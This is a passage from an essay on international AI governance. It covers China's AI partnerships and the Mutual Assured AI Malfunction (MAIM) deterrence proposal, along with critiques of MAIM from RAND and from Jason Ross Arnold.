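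China also has diplomatic reasons for its proposal. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world, at its main AI conference in July 2026. Many governments want affordable models and training for their workers more than they want limits on superintelligence, and an organisation can help with those without setting any limits. As long as the Trump administration rejects international regulation, no world body can limit frontier AI companies.

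In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a harsher alternative, which is to rely on the threat of sabotage. A state could secretly corrupt a rival's training run, then attack the data centre's power supply or computers, and use missiles if everything else failed. They argue that knowing this should deter each country from making a sudden attempt at superintelligence. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

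Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects requires neither a treaty nor trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, so governments should make the threat more predictable. They recommend that rivals state which projects would provoke an attack and build large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to attack first, in peacetime, over something its rival might soon achieve. An American president might doubt that China would bomb a data centre in Texas, and China's leaders might doubt that the United States would bomb one in China. A threat that nobody believes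 deters nobody, and carrying it out could start a war between nuclear powers.

Jason Ross Arnold raised a different problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a decisive advance in AI might be a better algorithm that a few researchers are testing on an ordinary cluster. A state could miss such an advance or attack a harmless project by mistake. Making AI projects easier to observe would help deterrence, but it would also help inspectors enforce a treaty, which would not require either country to bomb the other.
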